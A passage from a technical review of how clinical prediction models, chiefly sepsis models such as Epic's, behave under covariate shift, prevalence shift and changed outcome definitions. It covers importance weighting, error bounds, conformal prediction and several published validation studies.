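In the fever example, fever patients go from 20% to 80% of the total, so each one gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Each patient without fever gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The 60 sepsis cases with fever now count as 240 and the 40 without fever as 10, for a total of 250, which is the number the target hospital recorded. The weighted AUROC is 0.61. If staff treated every fever as sepsis, they would be wrong about 140 healthy and 40 septic patients at the development hospital, an error rate of 18%. The weighted rate is (140 × 4 + 40 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 57%, which is again correct for the target hospital.

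So weighting can be used to predict a fall in discrimination, but it does little to reverse one. Refitting the fever model to the weighted data would give the same two risks, 30% and 5%, and the same AUROC of 0.61. Van Amsterdam (2024) accordingly advises in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that a change in a causal model's discrimination may be no reason to refit it. Refitting with weights is useful when the model is too simple to be right for everyone, because it shifts the model's accuracy towards the kinds of patients most common at the new hospital.

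Researchers can also use weights to make validation sites comparable. In an abstract for the *MEMTAB 2020* symposium, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose standardising the AUROC this way, so that any remaining difference points to wrong coefficients. This would have been difficult in the sepsis study because the four health systems shared no patient records.

Weighting has a price in precision. Four fifths of the weighted total in the example comes from 200 patients, so the result depends heavily on them. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

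n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (200 × 16 + 800 × 0.0625), or about 308. The 1,000 weighted patients are roughly as informative as 308 patients drawn at the target hospital.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that, in large samples, adding a feature never raises the effective sample size. The size can fall very quickly. If other features shifted as much as fever did and all were independent, the expected effective sample size would be about 95 patients with two features including fever, 29 with three, and 3 with five. The paper therefore recommends selecting or condensing features before weighting. In medicine this carries a risk, because dropping a feature that affects the outcome can turn a covariate shift into a concept shift, which weighting cannot handle.

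### Bounds for weighted estimates

A weighted error rate needs an error bound before it can serve as a certificate. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derive several, all for the case in which the weights are known exactly. Let m be the number of held-out development patients, M the largest weight and R̂ the weighted error. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

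R ≤ R̂ + M √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

If the 1,000 patients in the example had been held out, the added term would be 15.5 percentage points with M = 4 and 95% confidence, so the certified upper bound on the error at the target hospital would be 72.5%. With 1,000 outcomes from the target hospital, the added term would be only 3.9 points.

This bound treats every patient as if they might have the largest weight. A second one uses d₂, the average squared weight in the development population:

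R ≤ R̂ + 2M log(1/δ) / 3m + √(2 d₂ log(1/δ) / m)

In the example, d₂ is 3.25, and m / d₂ is the effective sample size of 308. The margin shrinks only slightly, to 14.8 points. The second bound is much tighter than the first when large weights are rare. If a group makes up 0.1% of development patients and 2% of target patients, its members get a weight of 20. With 1,000 held-out patients, the first bound adds 77 points and the second adds 13.

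With continuous features such as age or blood pressure, the weights often have no upper limit. Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means only 0.05 apart. The ratio between them grows without limit in the tail, but the average squared weight is just 1.0025 because very few values fall that far out. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite d₂ and covers every model in a class at once, including whichever one the analyst picks after seeing the data. Ignoring logarithmic terms, this bound shrinks as m^(−3/8), more slowly than the m^(−1/2) of the earlier bounds. For the simplest class of models and a d₂ of 3.25, its margin is 84 points with 1,000 patients and 17 points with 100,000, which few hospitals would find useful.

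Even d₂ can be infinite. For a normally distributed feature, it is finite only if the standard deviation in the development data is more than about 71% of that in the target population. Cortes and colleagues simulated both cases. Learning with weights succeeded when the development data's standard deviation was 75% of the target's. When it was 30%, the error stayed close to 50%, which is as bad as guessing, even with 5,000 training points. A few extreme points had nearly all the weight.

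### Weighted conformal prediction

The bounds above concern a model's average error. Conformal prediction instead gives each patient a set or range of possible outcomes, and guarantees how often it will contain the true outcome. The ordinary method assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends it to a changed case mix.

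The common version needs a model that is already fitted, a separate group of development patients with known outcomes, the weight function w and the new patient's features. The analyst first gives each development patient a score for how badly the model predicted their outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome this can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Each score then gets a share of the total weight:

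w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where x stands for the new patient's features. The new patient's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to a score of infinity. To get 90% coverage, the analyst finds the score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 90%. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score for the new patient is no higher than that. If P(Y|X) is unchanged, overlap holds and the weights are right, the set contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%. The model itself can be as bad as it likes, though a bad model gives wide ranges or large sets.

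Suppose a hospital wants 85% coverage from the fever model. Of the 1,000 development patients, 760 have a score of 0.05 (no fever, no sepsis), 140 a score of 0.30 (fever, no sepsis), 60 a score of 0.70 (fever and sepsis) and 40 a score of 0.95 (sepsis without fever). Without weights, the cut-off is 0.30 and every patient's set contains only "no sepsis". This is right for 90% of patients at the development hospital, but for only 75% at the target hospital, where 25% have sepsis. With weights, the four groups count as 190, 560, 240 and 10, and the cut-off rises to 0.70. Patients with fever now get a set containing both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", while the rest still get only "no sepsis", so coverage at the target hospital rises to 99%.

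The guarantee holds, but doctors gain little from it. For 800 of the 1,000 patients, the set contains both outcomes and so is never wrong. The sets miss all ten patients who have sepsis without fever, and no others. Because the guarantee is an average over all patients, a method can meet it and still fail completely in a small group. Tibshirani and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no method can guarantee coverage at each value of a continuous feature, whatever the distribution, without giving infinitely wide ranges on average. The guarantee is also an average over possible development samples. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) gives bounds for the particular sample used, again assuming that the weights are known.

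Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five features. They created a covariate shift by resampling, so P(Y|X) was the same by construction, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. Without a shift, the ordinary method covered 90.2% of outcomes on average. After the shift it covered 82.2%, and using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it had without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size accounted for all of the extra variation.

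A hospital may not even have to share full records. In an example from the same paper, two hospitals differ in the proportion of patients with some sensitive attribute, but patients with the same attribute are alike at both. The weights then depend only on the ratio of the two proportions.

### When no similar patients exist

Without overlap, some weights are undefined. If a model's developers had data only on adults, the weight for a child is a positive number divided by zero. When overlap is poor but not absent, weighted conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee if the weights are correct, but it may need very large prediction sets. For example, if the development weights add up to 1,000 and a new patient's weight is above about 111, that patient has more than 10% of the total weight, and at 90% coverage the prediction set must contain every possible outcome.

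In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) used a Swedish registry of 166,394 heart attack survivors, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. They split the patients by age into a large "source" group and a "target" group, then fitted a model with seven predictors to both groups, weighting the source patients by their resemblance to the target group.

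In one scenario, all source patients were over 75 and all target patients were 75 or younger. The source weights added up to almost zero, and the weighted model performed exactly like one fitted to the target patients alone. Its calibration slope was 0.77 with 20,000 target patients and 0.94 with 67,678. At the registry's average rate, 20,000 patients would include only about 42 cardiac arrests.

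Weighting helped when the groups overlapped, with source patients aged 18 to 80 and target patients aged 57 to 103. With 20,000 target patients, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, the best of the methods compared. With 73,660, a model fitted to the target patients alone had a better slope than the weighted model, at 0.95 against 0.92. Elayan and colleagues recommend routine weighting because they saw no penalty for it, which does not quite fit the result with 73,660 patients. Weighting did not improve discrimination, since the unweighted model fitted to all patients had the highest AUROC in both overlapping scenarios. The study used one registry and shifts the researchers created. It also used outcomes from the target group, so it provides little evidence about a hospital that has none yet.

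### Estimated and capped weights

Hospitals do not know w(x) and have to estimate it. They usually pool the patients from both places and train a classifier to predict which place each patient came from. The classifier's odds for the target hospital, p(x) / (1 − p(x)), are proportional to the weight. This worked well in the aircraft data, where average coverage was 91.0% with both classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues tried. But the test was easy, because the data had only five features and the shift had exactly the form assumed by logistic regression, one of the two classifiers. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a point came from the shifted data, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by keeping its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

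Capping the odds at 99 solves a numerical problem, but it can also hide a lack of overlap. A patient unlike anyone in the development data should get a set containing every outcome, but with the cap may get a narrow set that has no guarantee.

Capping the weights makes the estimate less variable, but it can also change which population the weights represent. Elayan and colleagues limited each weight to 1 so that no source patient would count as more than one person. In the fever example, this cap would give weights of 1 and 0.25, and fever patients would make up half of the weighted total when they should be 80%. The estimated error from treating every fever as sepsis would then be 37.5%, although the true figure is 57%.

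Some clinical teams weight in the opposite direction. *Establishment of a risk prediction model for hydrocephalus complicated by neonatal bacterial meningitis* weighted the patients at the external hospital to resemble the training set, though some differences remained. Such a validation estimates how the model would perform if the external hospital had the original case mix, but doctors there need to know how it performs on their own patients.

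### Features that nobody recorded

All these guarantees require P(Y|X) to stay the same, and it can change when hospitals differ in unrecorded features. The hospital described earlier, which has no frail fever patients, has as many patients with fever as the development hospital, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. The weighted data predict 100 cases of sepsis but 60 occur, and the analyst could not have detected the problem from the recorded features.

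In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) name unrecorded genetic changes in tumours as one such cause. They studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The more two hospitals' patients differed, the worse the models' calibration was, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Their measure of difference combines features and outcomes, so it does not show how much of the difference was covariate shift.

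Bertsimas and colleagues also weighted the training patients to resemble an average population taken from a meta-analysis. This improved calibration in most comparisons and left discrimination about the same. One set of these weights depends on a patient's predicted risk, which the model computes from the features. Such weights change the share of patients in the sample who have given features, but not the proportion of those patients who relapse. By the definitions used here, they correct for covariate shift only, so Bertsimas and colleagues seem mistaken in presenting them as a correction for concept shift.

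*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes weights from a learned summary of the features, which eases the problem of having too many features. Its bounds include one error term for the summary and another for the estimated weights. The summary must still retain everything in the features that bears on the outcome, and it cannot supply relevant information that was never recorded.

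The original Epic model would be a poor candidate for any of these certificates. It used antibiotics as a predictor, and antibiotic orders are also part of the Sepsis-3 label, so local prescribing habits affect both X and Y. A certificate that applied performance measured at MetroHealth to Michigan would have to assume that patients with the same record entries have the same chance of a Sepsis-3 label at both sites. Michigan could check this assumption only after collecting its own outcomes, which would let it measure the model's performance directly.

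## Changed disease prevalence and the guarantees from recalibration

Prevalence shift multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor. A hospital that knows this factor can correct every prediction without refitting the model. Reweighting patients by their features does not correct for the shift.

### Correcting the odds

Let π be the prevalence. In odds form, Bayes' theorem is

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

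Under prevalence shift the first bracket is the same at both hospitals and only the second changes. Dividing the equation for the target hospital by the one for the development hospital gives

target odds = development odds × [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_dev / (1 − π_dev)]

The fever model comes from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, or odds of 1/9. At a hospital where 2% have it, the odds are 1/49, so the factor is 9/49, or about 0.18. A predicted risk of 30% is odds of 3/7, and multiplying by the factor gives odds of 0.079, or a risk of 7.3%. The 5% prediction for patients without fever becomes 1.0%. For 1,000 patients, the corrected risks add up to the 20 cases that occurred, whereas the uncorrected risks add up to 91. In a logistic regression, the correction adds the logarithm of the factor (here −1.69) to the intercept and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

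Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, point out that models built from case-control studies need the same correction. Such studies may recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, so the model learns a prevalence of 50%. In a population where 2% have the disease, its prediction of 50% should be corrected to 2%.

### False alarms when disease is rare

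The correction fixes the probabilities but does not make the alerts more accurate. The share of alerts that are true, or positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence:

odds that an alert is true = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If the fever model raises an alert for every fever, 60 of 200 alerts are true at the development hospital, or about two false alarms for each real case. At 2% prevalence, 12 of 164 are true, or almost 13 false alarms for each real case. If doctors act only on risks of 10% or more, the corrected model will raise no alerts, which ends the false alarms but also misses the 12 septic patients with fever.

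The RARE25 challenge, reported in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), measured this effect in real images. Eleven teams built programs to find early cancerous changes, or neoplasia, in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet linked to chronic acid reflux. The test set had 26,408 images, 12% of them with neoplasia. To imitate routine surveillance, the organisers also resampled it 1,000 times at a ratio of one image with neoplasia to 100 without.

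The best program had an AUROC of 0.92 on the full set. At a threshold that caught 90% of the neoplasia, 32% of its alerts were true. In the resampled sets, a median of 3.5% were true, or about 28 false alarms for each true one. The formula above predicts 3.3% from the full-set 32%. A close match is expected because the organisers changed only how many images of each kind they drew, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed.

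The winning RARE25 team recalibrated its program for the expected 1:100 ratio, citing *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (Godau and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a workflow for imaging models. According to Jaspers and colleagues, Godau's group considers prevalence especially important when recalibrating the scores, choosing the rule that turns a score into a decision, and assessing performance. It helps to keep these stages separate because recalibration of this kind normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it would not have improved the team's AUROC or its share of true alerts at 90% sensitivity. It matters when a doctor reads the score as a probability or applies a fixed threshold to it.

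The RARE25 datasets differed in more than prevalence. The training images came from two Dutch centres and the test images from 12 centres, and some training images had artefacts that the test images lacked. The runner-up's AUROC fell from 0.95 in cross-validation to 0.77 on a separate development set, which a change in prevalence alone cannot explain.

### Estimating prevalence without outcomes

Wan and colleagues note that a hospital using a model will find it hard to measure its own disease prevalence accurately. Two methods estimate prevalence from the new patients' features alone, provided that P(X|Y) has not changed.

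One starts from the model's known error rates. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, set out its modern form, though they later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. The analyst measures sensitivity and specificity on held-out development patients, then counts what share of the target patients the model flags. This share, q, includes true and false alarms:

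q = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At the 2% hospital, 164 of 1,000 patients have a fever, so q is 16.4% and the estimate is 1.9%. The small error comes from rounding to whole patients.

With more than two outcomes, the same idea needs a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of development patients who have outcome j and are predicted to have outcome i. If μ lists the share of target patients who receive each prediction, then w = C⁻¹μ gives the ratio of target to development prevalence for each outcome. The method requires that P(X|Y) be the same in both settings, that every outcome in the target setting also occur in the development data, and that C be invertible. For a yes-or-no outcome, C is invertible if the model flags cases and non-cases at different rates.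 The model can be badly calibrated, because the method uses only its error rates.

But a weak model gives a very imprecise prevalence estimate. Even if sensitivity and specificity are known perfectly, the fever model's estimate has a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points with 1,000 target patients, which is too wide to be useful when the prevalence is 2%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 107,000 patients. The error bound in Lipton and colleagues also grows as the model becomes less able to distinguish the outcomes.

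Saerens and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a model with missing data, and treat the target patients' outcomes as the missing data. The analyst takes the development prevalence as a first guess at the target prevalence and uses it in the odds correction for every target patient. The average of the corrected risks becomes the next guess, and the analyst repeats both steps until the guess stops changing. For the fever model, the guesses start at 10%, fall to 9.1%, 8.4% and 7.7%, and settle near 1.9% after roughly a hundred steps. This matches the confusion-matrix estimate because both methods can use only the share of target patients with a fever. If a model gives a range of scores, expectation-maximisation can use all of them, but they must be reasonably accurate probabilities for the development population.

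To compare the methods, Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial data with equal numbers of two classes and tested them at other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test data, expectation-maximisation estimated its share at 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix method at 18.1%. Both estimates were too close to the 50% in the training data, but correcting the networks' outputs with them still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with expectation-maximisation and 93.1% with the confusion matrix. Using the true share gave 94.0%.

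These tests satisfied the condition on P(X|Y) by design. When that condition fails, the methods can make correct predictions wrong. Suppose covariate shift raises the share of patients with a fever from 20% to 30%. The predicted risks of 30% with a fever and 5% without are still correct, and 12.5% of patients have sepsis. The confusion-matrix formula instead gives a prevalence of 32.5%, and the odds correction then raises the predicted risk for fever patients from a correct 30% to 65%. With the larger covariate shift described earlier, where 80% of patients have a fever, the formula gives a prevalence of 145%, which is impossible and so makes the error visible.

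### Prediction sets under prevalence shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, extend conformal prediction to prevalence shift, which they call label shift. They weight each development patient by outcome instead of by features:

w(y) = P_target(Y = y) / P_dev(Y = y)

A yes-or-no outcome has only two weights, so there is much less to estimate than under covariate shift. The rest of the method is the same, except that the new patient's weight depends on which outcome is being considered, so each outcome has its own cut-off. If the weights are exactly right and P(X|Y) is fixed, the coverage guarantee holds for any sample size.

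Suppose a hospital wants 85% coverage from the fever model, and sepsis has risen from 10% of patients to 25%. Without weights, every set contains only "no sepsis" and coverage is 75%. Weights of 2.5 for patients with sepsis and 0.83 for the rest raise the cut-off, so patients with fever get a set containing both outcomes and coverage rises to 90%. Of the 250 patients with sepsis, the sets still miss the 100 who have no fever. If sepsis had instead fallen to 2%, the unweighted sets would cover 98% of patients, although none of the sets would include sepsis.

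Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a method that needs no weights. It finds one cut-off from development patients who have the disease and another from those who do not, which guarantees coverage within each group. Coverage then also holds when the two groups are mixed at any prevalence, but the sets are larger. With the fever model and 85% coverage in each group, every patient's set would contain both outcomes.

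For yes-or-no outcomes, Podkopaev and Ramdas think calibrated probabilities may be more useful than prediction sets. They group patients with similar predictions and apply the odds correction to the observed frequency in each group. If the weights are known, the remaining error is at most 2κ times the error in the development frequencies, where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. When prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, κ is 5.4, so the bound allows an error of one percentage point in the original risk to grow to 11 points. The actual error would usually be much smaller. For example, if the original risk were estimated as 31% instead of 30%, the corrected risk would be 7.6% instead of 7.3%.

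When a hospital has to estimate the weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas can guarantee coverage only in the limit of very large samples. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for finite samples. The method puts a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted class's share at the target site, carries these intervals through the calculation of w, and chooses sets that are valid for every weight in the resulting range. On five datasets, including chest X-rays and a heart disease survey, it met its guarantee with smaller sets than several alternatives. However, it cannot compensate for a weak model. The fever model's data from 1,000 patients are compatible with any prevalence from 0% to about 7%, and the sets would have to be valid across that whole range.

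### The thrombosis rule in primary care

All these guarantees assume that P(X|Y) is fixed. The Wells rule, the thrombosis model mentioned earlier, shows what can happen when it is not. The rule uses signs, symptoms and risk factors to estimate the chance of a blood clot in a deep vein. *Guidelines on deep vein thrombosis* reports that its first version divided patients into three groups, in which 5%, 17% and 53% had a clot. Doctors can rule out a clot without an ultrasound scan if the score is low and a D-dimer blood test is normal.

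Oudega and colleagues tested the rule in primary care in 2005. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* reports that they found an unacceptable share of the low-risk group had thrombosis, even among patients with a normal D-dimer. A stricter cut-off would have halved missed clots, but more people would have been sent for scans.

Correcting for prevalence would have made the rule's errors worse, because it was already giving low scores to too many people with clots. Wan and colleagues assume that thrombosis is less common in primary care than among hospital patients, and if so, the correction lowers every predicted risk. If the odds of thrombosis were half as high as in hospital patients, for example, the 5% risk in the low-risk group would become 2.6%. The clots in people with low scores may have been milder or earlier, with fewer signs, which would be a case of the spectrum effect.

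Oudega's group recommended a new rule for primary care, and *Clinical decision rules in primary care* describes their rule as widely used there. But the evidence against the Wells rule is mixed. *Comparing the diagnostic performance of 2 clinical decision rules* (2011) tested both rules on 1,086 patients of family physicians, and Relias Media's *Diagnosing DVT in a Primary Care Setting* reports that both performed well and that the newer rule was apparently more cost-effective.

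### How often P(X|Y) stays fixed

Pulmonary embolism is another example. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* pooled patient records to compare 11 strategies for ruling out a clot in the lungs. Sensitivity was above 90% in every setting, but specificity was lower where the disease was more common. Specificity also varied within a single type of setting. For one strategy, among patients who went to emergency care without a referral, the 95% prediction interval was 9% to 44% for specificity, compared with 93% to 97% for sensitivity. Patients without a clot therefore seem to differ more between places than patients with one. Together with the link between prevalence and accuracy in thousands of Cochrane studies, this suggests that P(X|Y) is rarely exactly fixed in diagnosis.

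Lasko and colleagues explain that the causes of a disease, such as diet or genetics, are more common at some hospitals than others, and that the prevalence of the disease follows from these causes. A different mix of causes can also bring a different mix of subtypes, some of which are easier to recognise than others. Sadatsafavi and colleagues likewise argue that prevalence adjustment relies on strong assumptions about the causes of disease.

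How much a violation matters varies greatly. In the worked example from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, the causes of a disease become more common and prevalence rises from 10.9% to 17.6%. The true risks are then 40% and 8%. The odds correction changes the original risks of 30% and 4.5% to 42.9% and 7.6%, which removes most of the error.

The error is much larger for spiral CT scans for pulmonary embolism. If a doctor took the scans' accuracy estimated at the lowest prevalence (25%) and corrected for the highest (82%), the calculated chance of an embolism after a negative scan would be 59%. With the accuracy estimated at the highest prevalence, it is 14%.

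Estimates of prevalence go wrong in the same way. Suppose again that milder sepsis causes a fever in only 40% of patients, and that all the cases at the hospital with 2% prevalence are mild. The confusion-matrix method then estimates a prevalence of 1.1%, and the corrected risk for patients with fever is 4.1%, which is still much closer to the true 5.0% than the original 30% was.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* weakens the assumption by dividing each class into hidden subclasses, such as mild and severe disease. The method assumes that only the subclass frequencies change, and it estimates them from data without outcomes. Its tests used synthetic and remote-sensing data, so it is unclear how well the subclasses would match real forms of a disease.

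### Recalibrating first or finding the cause first

Once the target hospital has outcome data, it can choose a new intercept that makes the predicted number of cases match the observed number. This requires no assumption about P(X|Y), and many statisticians recommend it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) advise researchers in *Calibration* to consider updating a model when its predictions are poorly calibrated at validation.

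In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to recalibrating a model without first asking why it was wrong. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence developed at hospital A. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated because its pathologists assess tumours differently, and recalibrates it. If hospital A's practice is more typical, the original model is still better for most other hospitals. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's practice, the original model will soon be better there too.

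A new intercept can also hide an error. Under the concept shift described earlier, the fever model predicts 100 cases and 60 occur. Changing the intercept to match the total gives risks of 18.9% with fever and 2.8% without, but the true risks are 10% and 5%. The observed-to-expected ratio is now 1, even though the model overestimates risk in people with fever and underestimates it in those without. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a similar problem with two dementia models. Even with new intercepts, the models underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, apparently because the predictors had different effects in an older population.

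About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so most could not validate a sepsis model on their own patients. One practical reason to look for the causes of validation failures is that a known cause can help hospitals that have no validation data. For example, clinical records may mention a family history of prostate cancer only when the relative's disease was serious, while research studies record every case. Family history is therefore a stronger predictor in models built from clinical records, and a hospital can tell which kind of model suits it from how it records family history.

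But causes are hard to establish, as Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the explanations they collect are plausible but were proposed after the fact. Doctors need usable predictions in the meantime. It seems reasonable to recalibrate when local outcomes show a large error, check the result in separate groups of patients, and treat the recalibration as provisional until someone has looked for the cause.

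Swaminathan and colleagues describe a model of heart disease, diabetes and related conditions that overestimated risk in an Australian study. They list two explanations: more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs than when the model was developed, and the study defined cardiovascular disease differently. A lower predicted risk would mean that patients are better off only if the drugs were responsible for the overestimate.

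## Changed outcome definitions

A model can appear to fail at a new hospital just because researchers there define the outcome differently than its developers did. The original Epic sepsis model is the best-known suspected case.

### The 2021 Michigan validation

In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the centre's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

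The two evaluations used different outcomes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as cases if their hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team combined two clinical definitions, counting patients as cases if they met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

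Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected to Epic's definition because hospitals' billing practices differ and clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. But Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about how to define the onset and timing of sepsis.

Applying Epic's rule to Michigan's records would directly measure the effect of the definition. That requires knowing the exact rule, but published descriptions of it conflict. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes it as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) write in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that Epic used lactic acid values, which come from a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

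The outcome definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 at four health systems, the original model's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Other differences between hospitals can therefore produce a gap of about the same size. Epic trained the second version of the model, released in 2022, on Sepsis-3.

### One set of scores, three definitions

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), a study of version 2, is the closest thing to a controlled test of outcome definitions. Nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system first trained the model on about 250,000 of their own past encounters, with Sepsis-3 as the outcome. They then ran it from March to August 2024 without showing staff the scores, so the model could not influence treatment.

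The researchers labelled the same 198,494 encounters using three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the definition most often used in research. SEP-1, from a quality measure that Medicare applies to US hospitals, requires at least two signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

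| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

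The shares of true alerts and the warning times apply to thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity. The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alerts that are true, against sensitivity.

The patients and the model were the same in all three columns, so the 0.09 difference in AUROC came from the definitions alone. The model's AUROC was highest under SEP-1, although it was trained to predict Sepsis-3. Its precision was highest under Sepsis-3, so Dutta and colleagues describe performance as highest for that definition.

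Much of that advantage in precision comes from the larger number of cases. At the Sepsis-3 threshold, patients with sepsis were 4.3 times as likely to trigger an alert as patients without it. The same ratio, calculated from the published precision and incidence, is about 6.0 for SEP-1 and 3.1 for the Adult Sepsis Event. If sepsis had been as common under SEP-1 as under Sepsis-3, about 15% of alerts would have been true, compared with 11.4% for Sepsis-3.

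The incidence of sepsis may also explain the differences in calibration. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and compared them with observed frequencies. The average error was 0.05 for Sepsis-3, 0.06 for the Adult Sepsis Event and 0.07 for SEP-1. These errors are larger than the incidence of sepsis, but Epic's scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. If the scores averaged about 8 out of 100 and were too high for nearly everyone, subtracting the incidence under each definition from that average would give almost exactly these errors.

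The stricter definition in the fever example lowered the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.57, but a stricter definition can also raise it. If the definition had instead excluded 20 of the 40 septic patients without a fever and nobody else, the AUROC would be 0.80. SEP-1 seems to have had this effect. It counted fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, and they were more severe, which usually makes patients easier for a model to recognise. About 22% of SEP-1 patients died in hospital, compared with 19% under the Adult Sepsis Event and a smaller share under Sepsis-3.

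The onset time is another likely reason. SEP-1 put the onset latest, which gave the model more hours of data before the cut-off, while the Adult Sepsis Event put it earliest. The AUROC was higher for definitions with later onset times. When the researchers instead evaluated each score separately on whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.86 for SEP-1 and 0.84 for Sepsis-3, a gap of 0.02 compared with 0.05 in the main analysis.

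The choice of definition made more difference among admitted patients. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by patients who went home, and very few of them had sepsis under any definition. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.84 for SEP-1, 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event. Among patients admitted after a planned operation, it ranged from 0.91 for SEP-1 to 0.60 for the Adult Sepsis Event, though only 55 cases in this group met the SEP-1 definition. A hospital evaluating the software for its surgical wards could reach opposite conclusions depending on which definition it used.

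### Which predictions count

The software keeps producing new scores during a stay, so an evaluation also needs a rule for choosing which score to compare with the outcome. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this choice matters for the original Epic model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020 and a composite sepsis definition similar to the one in the 2021 validation. For each patient they took the highest score before a cut-off time, and they repeated the analysis with three different cut-offs.

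| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any order for sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate measurement. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Staff learn little from a score that rises after the order, because they already suspect sepsis.

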